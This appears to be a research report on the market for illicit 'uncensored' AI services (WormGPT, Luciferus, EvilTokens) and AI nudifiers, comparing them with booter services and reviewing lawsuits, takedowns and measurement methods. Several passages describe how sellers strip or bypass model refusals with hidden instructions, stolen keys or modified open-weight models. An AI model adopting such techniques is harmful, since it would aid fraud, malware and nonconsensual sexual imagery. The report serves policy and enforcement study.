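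Age may still be an obstacle. Large cryptocurrency exchanges generally require customers to be adults and to prove their identity, and many booter customers are teenagers. A 15-year-old may need help from an older friend or a seller who doesn't check age or identity. Exchanges could also refuse to send money to booters' addresses, much as PayPal refused to serve their accounts. Whether this would reduce sales is unknown, since operators can create a new address in seconds and customers can first move the money to their own wallet and pay from there.

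Bitcoin payments are visible to anyone, which is a drawback for operators. Karami and colleagues checked Lizard Stresser's leaked accounts against Bitcoin's public transaction record, which they could not have done with PayPal payments. Police have also begun to use this openness by attaching warnings to payments. If researchers collected booters' payment addresses as they once collected PayPal accounts, they could estimate revenue without waiting for a leak.

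Police may already have the data to measure how much cryptocurrency still deters customers. If the customer databases used in the April 2026 action include payments, police could calculate what share of registered users at Bitcoin-only booters ever bought a subscription. A share near Lizard Stresser's 1.4% would suggest the difficulty of paying still deters most users, although curiosity and free trials also affect the figure. A share of 15% to 23%, as at the booters that took PayPal, would suggest cryptocurrency is no longer much of an obstacle.

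## What is sold as an AI model without safety limits, and who supplies it?

Most products sold as "uncensored" or "hacker" AI are somebody else's model under a new name. In 2023 the model usually belonged to OpenAI. Since then, where researchers have identified the model, it has usually been an open-weight one. Some sellers take the money and deliver nothing. The known criminal services have few paying customers, and people on underground forums mostly use mainstream chatbots.

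### Four things a customer may be buying

These services give customers much the same chat window, but they differ in which model they use and which company could cut them off.

Some sellers use a commercial model through an ordinary account. The seller writes hidden instructions meant to keep the model from refusing and sends them with each customer's question. The AI company does the computing and bills the seller. One example is a version of WormGPT that appeared on the hacking site BreachForums in February 2025. The original WormGPT, launched in June 2023, was one of the first such products, and other sellers have reused the name. Researchers at the security company Cato Networks found that the 2025 version passed customers' questions to Grok, a model made by xAI, according to The Decoder's *Cybercriminals are upgrading WormGPT with new AI models*.

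A seller can also use a stolen account. AI companies recognise a paying customer by a login or a key, which is a string of characters that a program sends with each question. Anyone who steals the key can resell access while its owner gets the bill. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes stolen credentials as one way to get computing from AI companies for free, but it does not count cases. The share of the market that runs on stolen accounts is unknown.

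Other sellers run an open-weight model on rented hardware. They can download a copy that someone has already modified not to refuse requests, or keep the original and instruct it to act as an unrestricted AI. Another WormGPT, advertised in October 2024, used only instructions and ran on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral AI. If a seller hosts the model, its developer never sees the questions and has no account to close, but the seller still depends on whoever rents out the hardware.

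The last possibility is that there is no working model at all, and the customer pays and hears nothing more.

Some products fall between a scam and a working service. In December 2026 the Russian security company Positive Technologies and ITMO University published a study that included the leaked source code of one "hacker AI". According to Открытые системы's *В даркнете обычные языковые модели продают под видом «хакерского ИИ»* (2026), the service ran an open Mistral model with instructions to pose as an AI without limits. It drew its answers from public articles on cybersecurity. Customers got a chatbot much like one they could have had for free. The advertisements also promised automatic network scanning and viruses that change their own code, but neither feature existed.

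### The first systematic study

In *Malla*, the first systematic study of this market, Lin, Liao and colleagues (2024) examined 13,353 listings posted on nine underground marketplaces and forums between November 2022 and October 2023, and found 14 services for sale from 11 sellers. They also searched Poe and FlowGPT, two ordinary websites where anyone can publish a chatbot built on an existing model, and found 198 chatbots that would write malicious code, phishing emails or fake websites. The study counts all 212 as "malicious services", but only the 14 were businesses like booters.

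The researchers identified eight underlying models: four from OpenAI, two from Anthropic, and two altered open-weight models. Commercial suppliers were even more dominant among the 198 public chatbots, only two of which used an open-weight model. Of the seven paid services whose model the researchers could identify, six used an OpenAI model.

The study's "uncensored" label can make some services that depend on OpenAI look independent. The label covers any model that produces harmful text without filtering, including two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. Services built on these models needed OpenAI as much as the others did, and three stopped working when OpenAI retired the models in January 2024. OpenAI was replacing old products, not pursuing criminals, but the effect was the same as cutting off a wholesaler that several booters depend on.

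Eight of the 14 services charged by the month, from about $65 to $199, while a typical booter cost $10 to $20. Others charged by the message or sold a copy for a one-time fee of as little as $10. Price was a poor guide to quality. BadGPT, at $120 a month, did worse on most of the tests than Evil-GPT, which cost a one-time $10.

Lin and colleagues obtained nine of the 14 services and gave each of them 31 requests, taken mostly from the sellers' own advertisements. Depending on the service, 5% to 67% of the requests for malicious code produced a program that compiled, meaning that a computer could at least process it. The researchers then tested 22 programs meant to exploit two known security flaws, and none worked. In a survey of 83 people, respondents recognised 78% of the phishing emails written by these services and public chatbots, compared with 69% of phishing emails written before such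 models existed.

These tests covered the models of 2023. A service built on a 2026 model could write far better code, so the results are no reason to think today's products are harmless.

### How many of the services were scams?

Lin and colleagues paid for WormGPT, FraudGPT and BLACKHATGPT but never received access to any of them. Forum users reported the same experience with WormGPT and described FraudGPT, DarkBERT and DarkBARD as scams. The seller of DarkBERT refused to deal with the researchers after becoming suspicious of their questions.

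So there is no proof of a working product for five of the 14 services, including the ones that became best known. Some of the five may still be real, since a seller who suspects that a customer is a researcher has good reason to keep quiet.

WormGPT also has the best evidence of revenue. The researchers found one Bitcoin and one Ethereum address that it used, and counted $28,325 in payments to them between 20 July and 12 September 2023, or about $16,000 a month. That is several times what a typical booter earned, but less than vDOS's $25,000 a month. The study reports that the amounts matched WormGPT's prices, but the 27 Bitcoin payments averaged almost $1,000 and the 57 Ethereum payments about $27, while a subscription cost around €109 a month. The total shows that people paid WormGPT's owners, but it is a weak basis for estimating how many did and doesn't show that they received anything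 in return.

Booter operators have less opportunity for this kind of fraud, because a customer can check at once whether an attack has knocked an opponent offline, and a booter that fails soon gets a bad reputation. A chatbot that produces plausible code is harder to judge, especially for a buyer who can't program. Where sellers deliver little, police could make customers distrust the whole market without misleading them.

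### What has changed since 2023

Prices for these models have fallen. MessiahGPT costs $8 a month (Antipov, 2026, *ChatGPT для плохих парней*, "ChatGPT for bad guys"). Its sellers market it to criminals for writing ransomware and phishing kits (Ticong, 2026, *‘MessiahGPT’ AI Service Promises Ransomware, Phishing Kits, and Malware*). An ordinary subscription costs $20 to $50 a month (CNews, 2026, *Начинающим злоумышленникам продают обычные нейросети под видом хакерского ПО*). A later WormGPT is cheaper than the original, at about $50 a month or $220 for life (TechChannel News, *Underground AI models like WormGPT and KawaiiGPT resurface*).

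The best-described recent service is Luciferus. Markovic (2026), in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum*, reports that the security company Sophos found it advertised on the Exploit forum in August 2026. The seller claimed to run his own 120-billion-parameter model. Sophos could not confirm this and thinks, with low confidence, that Luciferus is built on Qwen, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba. When Sophos asked the cheapest version for a program that controls someone else's computer, it supplied source code, which Sophos did not run.

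| Service | Seen or reported | Price | Model behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight monthly services in the first study | 2023 | About $65 to $199 a month | OpenAI's in all three cases identified |
| WormGPT, first variant | October 2024 | Unclear | Mixtral, open-weight |
| WormGPT, second variant | February 2025 | Unclear | Grok, commercial |
| MessiahGPT | August 2026 | $8 a month | Unknown |
| Luciferus | August 2026 | $35 to $75 a month on the forum, $22 to $47 on its website | Possibly Qwen, open-weight |
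| "Hacker AI" with leaked code | December 2026 | $60 to $700 for products of this kind | Mistral, open-weight |

Illicit model services now cost about as much as booters, so a difference in price no longer undermines the comparison. The cheapest model service costs less than a typical booter did.

The table also suggests a move from commercial models to open-weight ones. Of the four later services with an identified model, three probably ran on open weights, compared with one of the seven paid services in the first study. Four publicised cases are not a representative sample, and security companies may find some kinds of service easier to trace. But there is good reason to expect such a move. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports complaints from forum users that since late 2024 ways around the refusals of commercial models have been hard to find and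 usually last only days. A seller who relies on these workarounds has to keep replacing them or disappoint subscribers, whereas an open-weight model doesn't change once the seller has downloaded it.

Choosing an open-weight model also means giving up less capability than it once did. Positive Technologies and ITMO estimate that open-weight models take 5 to 13 months to reach the level of closed systems on cybersecurity tasks, according to Открытые системы.

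Sellers still advertise on hacking forums, Telegram and their own websites, as they did in 2023. Several of the 2023 services took cryptocurrency, some through ordinary payment software for online shops, and they used mainstream companies such as Cloudflare and Netlify to host or protect their websites. Less is known about how sellers take payment today, since the reports on Luciferus and MessiahGPT mainly cover the products and their prices.

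### How many people pay?

Nobody has counted the customers of the whole market. The figures that exist come from single services, and they are small.

| Service | Users | Paying customers |
|---|---|---|
| "Hacker AI" with leaked code | More than 4,000 registered | About 200 |
| WormGPT, July to September 2023 | Unknown | 84 payments |
| WormGPT on Mixtral, 2024 | About 7,500 Telegram subscribers | Unknown |

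The Telegram subscriber count comes from Information Security Buzz and probably includes many people who were only curious, since following an account is free.

The most useful figure comes from the leaked service, because its data cover both registrations and payments. About 5% of its registered users paid, well below the 15% and 23% at the two booters that took PayPal but above the 1.4% at Lizard Stresser, which took only Bitcoin. The comparison is rough because the published accounts of the leak do not give the period or the payment methods.

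If each of the 200 paid the lowest price that Positive Technologies found for such products, the owner took in $12,000. That would be a poor living for one person in many countries if it took a year to earn, but about half of vDOS's monthly income if it took a month.

### Do criminals want these products?

Hughes, Collier and Thomas looked for an answer in the CrimeBB archive, a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They selected 97,895 discussions from November 2022 to December 2025 that matched a list of AI terms, sorted them by topic with software and read about 3,200 themselves. Two of the three had also worked on the studies of booter takedowns.

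The researchers found plenty of curiosity about what they call "Dark AI" but hardly any sign that it helped anyone. Most people who mentioned these products were asking for free access or speculating about the future of hacking, and reviewers often called the products useless. The researchers saw no significant evidence that beginners had learned from them or built working tools with them. Interest has declined since early 2024, and even WormGPT, the most famous product, always appeared in fewer than 25 discussions at a time.

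When the sellers of one well-known product closed it, people claiming to be its developers agreed with the critics. They wrote that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions, and that anyone could get the same results with a well-known trick or a free model.

Forum users showed more interest in mainstream products. They traded accounts for the main chatbots, looked for cheap premium subscriptions because they kept hitting usage limits, and asked how to get around bans. They often wanted help with ordinary programming, which no chatbot refuses. Where AI changed criminal business, it was mostly in bulk work such as filling websites with text to fool search engines, running social media bots and writing to the victims of romance scams. Hughes and colleagues conclude that refusals hinder beginners, but also found that beginners still preferred ready-made attack scripts, which forums offer cheaply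 or for free.

*All the Pieces Matter!* (2026), a study of fraud on the dark-web forum Dread, supports the same conclusion. It divides a fraud into stages, from acquiring tools and data to taking the money. It counts only eight mentions of AI among more than 1,000 events in the stages where criminals carry out the fraud and extract the money. Most talk of AI concerned the earlier work of building the ability to commit fraud.

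Forum posts are imperfect evidence of what people do, because someone who has found a profitable use for a chatbot has good reason to keep it secret. Hughes and colleagues reply that sellers on these forums would gladly have advertised a success, and that where AI did change a business, people discussed it openly. The larger problem is that the discussions they analysed most closely end in December 2025, and models have become much better at programming and hacking since then. The researchers also collected posts up to July 2026, in which mentions of Claude, Anthropic's mainstream model, rose quickly in early 2026.

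Security companies tend to be more alarmed. Sophos says services like Luciferus let less skilled people do what once took experienced developers. This may become true, but Sophos's evidence is one answer containing code it did not test. Companies that sell protection also benefit when a threat looks large. Positive Technologies and ITMO collected 55 documented cases of AI use in cyberattacks, so attackers clearly do use AI, but that doesn't show whether any of them bought it from an illicit service.

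The weak demand matters more than the low prices for the comparison with booters. A booter carries out an attack for a customer who lacks the skill to do it himself, while an illicit model service gives him advice or code that he then has to use, and a beginner may get stuck at that step. AI agents, which can carry out long tasks without supervision, could remove this difference, but nobody has yet measured whether they have done so for paying customers of illicit services.

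### What each answer costs the seller

Once a booter's operator has rented an attack server, launching another attack costs almost nothing, while the operator of a model service must pay for the computing each time a customer asks a question or get someone else to pay for it.

Suppose a customer pays p dollars a month and asks n questions, and each answer costs the seller c dollars. The seller keeps

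p − n × c

and loses money on anyone who asks more than p/c questions. Sellers do not publish c, but their prices give a rough idea. In 2023 DarkGPT charged $0.78 for 50 messages, or about 1.6 cents each. Unless its owner was selling at a loss or using somebody else's account, an answer cost less than that. At 1.6 cents an answer, an eight-dollar subscription would cover about 500 questions a month. That is generous for a curious teenager but not for a program that sends questions all day.

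This gives sellers a reason to charge by use or to reserve heavy use for expensive plans. DarkGPT and FreedomGPT sold messages in bundles. Luciferus offers dedicated computing power only in a plan whose price each customer negotiates.

A seller who rents hardware has mostly fixed costs, so he needs enough subscribers to cover the rent. If a suitable machine cost $500 a month, for example, a service charging $35 a month would need 15 subscribers to break even. Like a small booter, such a service could lose its profit if just a few subscribers left. Smaller models need less hardware, which may be why the leaked service used an open Mistral model rather than something larger.

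A third way is to use computing that an AI company gives away. Hou and colleagues found 513 open-source projects that let other programs use free access meant for a company's own website or app. The projects, 93% of which dated from 2026, drew on 64 AI services, most often the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. About a fifth of the routes the projects used could choose or switch between several accounts, so a user with many accounts could exceed the free limit for one.

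Of the 62 services with published terms, 58 prohibited at least one of the practices involved. But these projects are not illicit model services in the sense used here, because they supply cheap answers and need not remove the model's refusals. They could, however, provide the computing for such a service. Hou and colleagues did not study how many do, but mention one reseller, Poison Claude, that offered discounted access by pooling promotional credits from Amazon's cloud business.

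Free or stolen computing lets sellers charge low prices, but it leaves them dependent on companies that want to stop them. The owner of a stolen key may notice the bill, and a company that offers free use can lower its usage limit. A seller who pays for his own hardware earns less from each customer but has to avoid detection by fewer people.

### Sexual images of real people

Services that make sexual images of real people without their consent attract different customers. Buyers do not need programming skills or an interest in professional crime. They supply a photograph of someone they know or have seen online and receive a finished image. The product is closer to a booter attack than WormGPT is, because the customer gets the harmful result itself rather than advice on how to produce it. This similarity is inferred from what the services sell, not from a study of their customers.

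The use of a mainstream product has already shown that there is demand for AI models with few safety limits. In early 2026 people used Grok's image generator, which was built into the social network X, to make sexualised and violent images of real people, and critics called for a ban on the whole platform. Hughes and colleagues point out that Grok, xAI's model, was promoted as having very few restrictions on sexual content. Users did not have to alter a model or find a seller on a forum.

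Grok does not count as an illicit model service, since its owner offered the feature openly and nobody had to remove any safety limits. Specialised sellers can start from an open-weight image model instead. Enthusiasts have long adapted such models to particular subjects with a method called LoRA, which changes a small part of a model and works on home computers. Hughes and colleagues cite research showing that communities of child abusers have also used it to produce the material they want and to get around restrictions.

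Neither the Grok affair nor the forum research provides sales figures for dedicated image services. The nearest measured market is text-based sexual role-play. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) searched seven ordinary directories of AI tools and found 52 web applications that ran on models without effective refusals. Thirty-seven of them offered sexual role-play, and only 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. These counts don't measure how many people use each site, but if customers split in the same ratio, the market for sexual role-play would be several times larger than the one for cybercrime.

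One of the role-play services, Muah.AI, had more than 14,000 active users on its discussion server and sold memberships for $19.99 to $99.99 a month. The researchers found 183 accounts whose owners said they had paid at some point since September 2023. The true number of paying users is probably much higher, since most have no reason to mention that they paid.

### Lawful services with few restrictions

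Lin, Li and colleagues call all sexual role-play "malicious", but most of it involves fictional adults and is legal in many countries. Those 37 applications should not be counted as illicit just because of the models they use. Nor should WhiteRabbitNeo, which began as an open-source project for people who test computer security with the owner's permission. Forum users ask for free access to it, and criminals could misuse it, but it also has lawful customers who need answers that an ordinary chatbot might refuse.

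A service whose model answers everything is therefore illicit only if the seller also offers it for criminal or forbidden uses. An advertisement on a hacking forum that promises ransomware is enough to show this. A general chatbot with few limits and no such promise is usually lawful, even if some of its customers are criminals.

A service can break a model supplier's rules without helping anyone commit a crime. Of the 52 applications, 25 charged money or otherwise made commercial use of a model whose licence did not allow it. Lin and colleagues (2025) treat this as further evidence of abuse, but a developer who forbids commercial use may have no objection to the conversations themselves. The service's owner could still be sued for breach of contract.

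Counts of models are even less useful for measuring the illicit trade. The same researchers classified 11,598 models on the sharing website Hugging Face as uncensored and found that 25 of them had more than a million downloads each. The most popular, with 19 million downloads, was an early Mistral model that its maker had released without any moderation, not one that someone had stripped of safety limits. Most people who downloaded it presumably wanted it for ordinary uses.

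A single service can also have both lawful and criminal users. Muah.AI forbids role-play involving child sexual abuse and has removed such material, but some users disguised it to get around the rules. Closing the service would stop those users, but it would also cut off thousands of adults who had done nothing illegal. Police who seized a booter rarely faced this problem, because almost everyone who paid for one wanted to attack somebody.

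## What has been tried against illicit model services so far?

Companies and civil lawyers have done more against illicit model services than police have. Since 2023 they have sued sellers, seized websites, closed accounts, removed apps and withdrawn card payments, and some services have shut down. There is no good evidence that fewer people use such services as a result. The closest thing to a controlled study, on fake sexual images, found that forum posts increased after a large site closed, but it did not measure the use of any model.

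### Services for fraud and hacking

The original WormGPT closed in August 2023, about two months after its launch, and its sellers blamed the publicity. Other sellers later reused the name. Lin and colleagues counted payments to WormGPT's wallets from the weeks before and after the closure. Splitting these payments by date would show whether people kept paying after the official closure.

Microsoft filed a civil complaint under seal against a group of resellers in December 2024, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), members of a network it calls Storm-2139 collected leaked login details from public websites and used them to enter customers' accounts with AI services, including Microsoft's own. They then got around the services'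 safety limits and resold the access. Buyers made sexual images of celebrities, among other things.

Microsoft's *[Proposed] Amended Complaint* relies on American laws against computer fraud, the bypassing of copyright protections and the misuse of trademarks. These laws let Microsoft sue as a victim, without waiting for police. But its claims depend on the sellers having misused Microsoft's systems, so they would be little help against someone who runs a downloaded model on rented hardware.

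The court let Microsoft seize one website. When it unsealed the filings in January 2025, some members of the group blamed each other, and people in its chat channels published personal details of Microsoft's lawyers, according to The Record's *Microsoft names developers behind illicit AI used in deepfake scheme*. The quarrels suggest the case frightened some of them. In February, Microsoft named four developers in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam, and said it was preparing criminal referrals. Microsoft's logs could show whether the use of stolen accounts fell, but the announcement gives no such figures.

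Model providers can also act without a court by closing accounts that break their rules. OpenAI and Anthropic publish reports describing how particular offenders used their models before being banned. But a provider usually cannot tell whether a banned customer stopped, opened another account or switched to a different model.

The largest action of 2026 was against EvilTokens, a phishing service that ran from February to September. It stole the digital tokens that keep people logged in to their email. A chatbot then searched each victim's inbox for payments and trusted contacts, and suggested whom to impersonate. Greig (2026), in *Two arrested in UK after Microsoft takedown of 'Eviltokens' AI-chatbot for cybercriminals*, reports that the service used several companies' models and that OpenAI helped with the takedown. EvilTokens sold AI help with a crime by subscription, but it is unclear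 whether it fully fits the definition of an illicit model service, because the published accounts don't explain how its owners got the models to do this work.

Microsoft and its partners disrupted EvilTokens, a cybercrime service for financial fraud, under a US court order of 15 September. They seized 50 websites and disabled more than 175 supporting domains (Kapko, 2026), although Greig puts the number of domains at 150. Three days later, London police arrested two men on suspicion of money laundering and of making articles for use in fraud, and then released them on bail. No one has yet published figures on what EvilTokens' roughly 1,000 customers did next.

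The payment records tell us more about those customers. EvilTokens charged $1,500 to join and $500 a month. The cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase traced about $1.1 million in revenue, in more than 1,000 deposits from more than 700 addresses, up to June 2026. If a deposits were joining fees and b were monthly payments, then roughly:

a + b = 1,000 and 1,500a + 500b = 1,100,000

This gives 600 joining fees and 400 monthly payments, which is plausible for about 700 customers. If each address belonged to one customer, more than half paid only once. Like booter customers, many may have tried the service and left. But some had just joined by June, and others may have paid from a new address each time.

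### Lawsuits against nudifiers

In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudifier websites, which turn photographs of clothed people into fake nudes. Engadget's *San Francisco aims to take down AI undressing websites in new lawsuit* reports that Chiu accuses them of breaking laws on revenge pornography, deepfake pornography and child pornography, as well as California's unfair competition law. It is a civil case, so the city can win an injunction without convicting anyone.

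The first judgment in San Francisco's case against websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography took ten months. In June 2025, the company Briver agreed to a permanent ban on running such sites and to a $100,000 penalty (San Francisco City Attorney, *City Attorney shuts down 10 websites that create nonconsensual deepfake pornography*, 2025). Ten sites had closed by then. City Attorney David Chiu said his office had traced operators partly through the search and payment companies they used (ABC7 News, *SF shuts down 10 of the world's most-visited websites*).

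By February 2026 the city had served eight defendants and settled with two, and it expected to win default judgments against at least three more. Chiu said that 11 sites had shut down, "at least in California" (Mantzarlis, 2026, *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*), so some may have blocked only Californian visitors.

The traffic figures do not show whether the suit reduced use, because they cover different sites. The 16 sites received 200 million visits in the first half of 2024, or about 33 million a month, according to The Decoder's *San Francisco sues websites over non-consensual AI-generated deepfake porn*. Ten leading nudifiers received just over 10 million visits in October 2025, about two-thirds fewer, according to *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* in Indicator, a publication on digital deception. Indicator also found that visits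 to its ten sites had risen by 4% in six months, a period that includes the closures of June 2025.

One of those ten, Clothoff, grew much faster. Its 1.98 million visits in October were more than double its monthly average from December 2024 to May 2025, a gain of about a million. The whole group gained only about 400,000, so the other nine together probably lost visitors. Clothoff may have picked up customers from closed sites, as the largest surviving booter did after the 2018 seizures, or it may have outcompeted its rivals.

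### Advertisements, app stores and search

In June 2025 Meta sued the Hong Kong company behind CrushAI, a nudifier, to stop it advertising on Facebook and Instagram. Other nudifiers kept advertising there. Indicator found at least 9,156 ads for 11 tools that had run since 10 September, and more than 25,000 over the year. These counts include only the ads its reporters found, so they can't show whether the total number of ads rose or fell after the suit.

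Even a complete ban on such ads would have a limited direct effect on the largest services. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research organisation, analysed visits to the ten most popular sites in ISD's *Mapping the 'Nudify' Tools Ecosystem* (2026):

| How visitors arrived | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Typed the address or used a bookmark | 52.4% |
| Search engine results | 25% |
| Link from another website | 16.1% |
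| Social media | 3.6% |
| Display ads | 2.7% |

Social media and display ads together brought in about one visit in 16. Their long-term importance is greater, because someone who first comes through an ad may later return directly. Small nudifiers depend more on ads. Indicator's *Meta is still running thousands of ads for AI nudifiers* found that the ads on Meta mostly promoted minor sites and apps, while the leading services relied on adult websites for referrals and seemed to have many repeat customers.

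App stores produced a clearer change. In January 2026 the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, identified 55 apps on Google's store and 47 on Apple's that could undress people in photographs. Each company then removed more than two dozen, according to the group's *Dangerous by Design*. The group still found such apps when it searched both stores for words like "nudify" and "undress". Business Today's *Banned but booming* (2026) reports that after the group published those findings, Apple removed another 15 apps and Google seven.

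In its own searches of the two stores, ISD found numerous apps under common nudifier terms in March 2026 and none under the same terms in June. This is good evidence that the stores acted against apps sold openly as nudifiers. But people also use face-swapping and photo-editing apps to make fake nudes, and a search for "nudify" would not find those.

Search engines had done less against nudifiers than the app stores had, and less than they have done against booters. When ISD searched Google, Bing and Yahoo using simple terms, all three returned nudifiers on the first page, often through articles listing the "best" ones.

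American authorities have also seized websites. The Justice Department seized domains that published fake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September 2026, the Manhattan District Attorney seized 12 more sites, which sold sexual images made from pictures of about 1,200 real people. The second case began with one victim's complaint and relied on a New York law against publishing such images (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). Prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced the seizures, and the District Attorney said many similar sites were still running. Both actions targeted finished images, so they probably did little to stop people from making new ones with a nudifier.

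### What happened after MrDeepfakes closed

The best attempt to measure a closure's effect concerns MrDeepfakes, a website where people shared and requested fake pornography. Its operators shut it down on 5 May 2025, saying that a "critical service provider" had permanently withdrawn. A week earlier, the US House of Representatives had passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images, real or fake, of people without their consent. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, treated the two events as one and looked for their effect on three other forums.

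They used a method called synthetic control. On each forum they took the section for fake images and built a comparison from sections for other kinds of pornography. If Y(t) is the number of posts about fakes in week t, and Y₁(t), Y₂(t) and so on are the posts in the other sections, then:

gap(t) = Y(t) − [w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + …]

The weights w are zero or more and add up to one. The researchers chose them to make the gap as small as possible in the months before the House vote. The gap after the vote is the estimated effect. To judge whether it could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each of the other sections, as if it had been the one affected, and ranked the results. The first row below has rank 1 of 27 because no other section on that forum moved as far from its earlier pattern.

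| Forum and measure | Average weekly gap, May to September 2025 | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, posts of fakes | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| Website A, newly active contributors | +111 | 1 of 27 |
| Website B, posts tagged "AI-generated" | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Website B, contributors to that tag | +11 | 1 of 56 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Fakes" | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Website B, posts tagged "Celebrities" | −65 | 8 of 48 |
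| 4chan, posts on a request board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

Activity did not fall significantly on any of the three forums. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that users mostly moved from one site to another, though they also note net growth. Their figures suggest that growth was the larger part. MrDeepfakes had 48,734 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week, and Website A alone gained more than five times that many weekly posts. Website A also gained about 2,560 newly active contributors in 23 weeks, whereas only 1,880 people ever posted on MrDeepfakes. Some of those newcomers may have watched MrDeepfakes without posting, and some may be earlier contributors counted again after a long break, but displacement is still unlikely to explain most of the rise.

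Better image generators are an obvious alternative explanation. They would have increased posts of AI fakes in 2025 whatever happened to MrDeepfakes, without increasing posts in the comparison sections, which hold other kinds of pornography. The timing on two of the forums also complicates the link to MrDeepfakes. Website A began to outpace its comparison section in mid-March, six weeks before the vote, and 4chan was offline for 11 days in April.

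The study also provides little evidence about the law's eventual effect. Its data end in September 2025, and platforms had until May 2026 to set up a system for removing images. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro saw no sign of removals on any of the forums. They measured how people reacted to the law's announcement and the loss of one large site, before anyone enforced the law on those forums.

### How Civitai lost its card payments

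Civitai is a lawful website where people share image models and small add-ons that adapt a model to a particular subject, including a real person. It is therefore closer to a supplier of nudifiers than to an illicit service. Customers could also pay in a currency called Buzz to generate images on the site.

In May 2025 Civitai banned some adult content and restricted images of real people at its payment processor's request, but the processor left anyway. From 23 May users could no longer buy Buzz or start a membership by card, according to 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off*. Civitai then banned models and images of real people altogether, telling users that other payment companies required this before they would continue talks, as *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports.

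Losing card payments led Civitai to change its rules within weeks, faster than the San Francisco suit produced its first judgment. But the site kept taking money by turning to cryptocurrency, and in July it still had no new card processor. That month a competitor, Tensor.Art, also announced restrictions, citing card companies' requirements. Nobody has published figures on how much either company's income or users' output fell. People who had already downloaded a model of a real person could keep using it.

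A card ban would hurt nudifiers less because many already disguise their payments. ISD found that many sites display the logos of familiar payment companies to win trust, then send the customer through a cryptocurrency intermediary. Most Telegram bots that make fake nudes accept Telegram Stars, a currency sold through Apple's and Google's app stores. Lakatos's *AI nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* reviewed 85 nudifiers and found that some took card payments through Coinbase, PayPal and others, directly or through an intermediary.

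### What the law covers

No general law in the United States, Britain or the European Union forbids selling a model that never refuses, or asking it a question. Sellers and users break the law through what they do with the model or how they got it. The main laws as of late 2026 are these:

| | Seller | User |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Computer-fraud law if the access is stolen; fraud and conspiracy laws; state laws on unfair business | Laws against the crime committed; federal ban on publishing intimate images without consent |
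| United Kingdom | Laws against making or supplying articles for fraud or hacking | As in the US, plus a ban on creating or requesting such images of adults |
| European Union | National laws against supplying hacking tools | National laws, which must ban publishing fake intimate images by June 2027 |

The British arrests in the EvilTokens case show how existing law can apply to AI tools. Making a tool for fraud is an offence whether or not it contains AI, so prosecutors need to prove the tool's purpose but don't have to prove how its model worked.

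Laws on sexual images have changed most. Donald Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove such images when a victim asks, as IBTimes UK's *'Nudify' Apps Still Appear In Apple, Google Platforms Despite Policy Bans* explains. The Act covers publication, so it may not apply to a nudifier that sends an image to one customer. In the two weeks after the Act passed, Indicator's *AI nudifiers pivot to video* found ten nudifiers still using mainstream platforms to reach customers or take payment.

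Britain has gone further by making it a crime, since 6 February 2026, to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent or to ask someone else to create one. ISD also lists the Crime and Policing Act 2026 among the measures aimed at companies that enable such images. Britain's online safety law still covers app stores only partly. On 1 April, nearly eight weeks after the offence took effect, 163 of the 181 nudifiers that ISD had found still appeared to open from a British connection, and only two of those checked visitors' ages.

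The EU's AI Act mainly regulates companies that develop or deploy AI systems. In 2026 EU legislators moved to add a ban on systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent.

### Why the effects are hard to measure

Honeypots cannot record questions to a chatbot, because the questions and answers travel over an encrypted connection between the customer and the seller's server. If the customer runs the model on their own computer, they aren't sent over the internet at all. The nearest thing to a honeypot is a bait key, a working login that a researcher leaves in public to see who uses it and what they ask. It would catch only people who use stolen accounts.

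Researchers must therefore rely on indirect measures. Website traffic is the easiest to get, but a takedown can increase it. When Cloudflare stopped protecting Kiwi Farms, a harassment forum, in September 2022, visits immediately rose by about 50% and visitors by 85%, probably because of the publicity, according to *No Easy Way Out* (2023). High traffic in the week after a seizure may come from many journalists and few customers. Traffic figures also leave out Telegram bots.

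Wallet receipts are better because they exclude curious visitors, who do not pay. The receipts at EvilTokens also match its published prices, unlike those at WormGPT. But someone first has to link a wallet address to a service. Coinbase could do this in an investigation, but outside researchers usually see only the addresses sellers show to customers. Receipts also miss anyone who uses a free trial or pays by card.

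The number of accounts that a model provider bans depends on how hard it looks for abuse. If OpenAI doubled its bans in a year, abuse might have grown, or its detection might have improved. A provider could make the figures more useful by running one unchanged detector over a random sample of conversations every month, although they would still leave out every service that runs on an open-weight model.

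Forum posts go back years and are free to collect, but a drop in posts may only mean that people have moved to private channels. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) found that nudifier threads on 4chan linked to longer-lasting, less visible places. ISD warns that its monitoring misses most private groups on Telegram, Discord and WhatsApp.

Victim reports measure harm most directly, but they are few and hard to trace to a service. San Francisco's chief deputy city attorney told the Los Angeles Times that a fake nude carries no mark linking it to a website (*AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney's lawsuit*, 2024). Microsoft could connect only 13 complaints, with losses of $1.7 million, to EvilTokens, although investigators linked the service to more than 12,000 compromised inboxes. Customers had paid $1.1 million for access by June. If their total gains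 had been only $1.7 million, many would have made little or no profit, so the true losses were probably far higher.

### Two studies that could work

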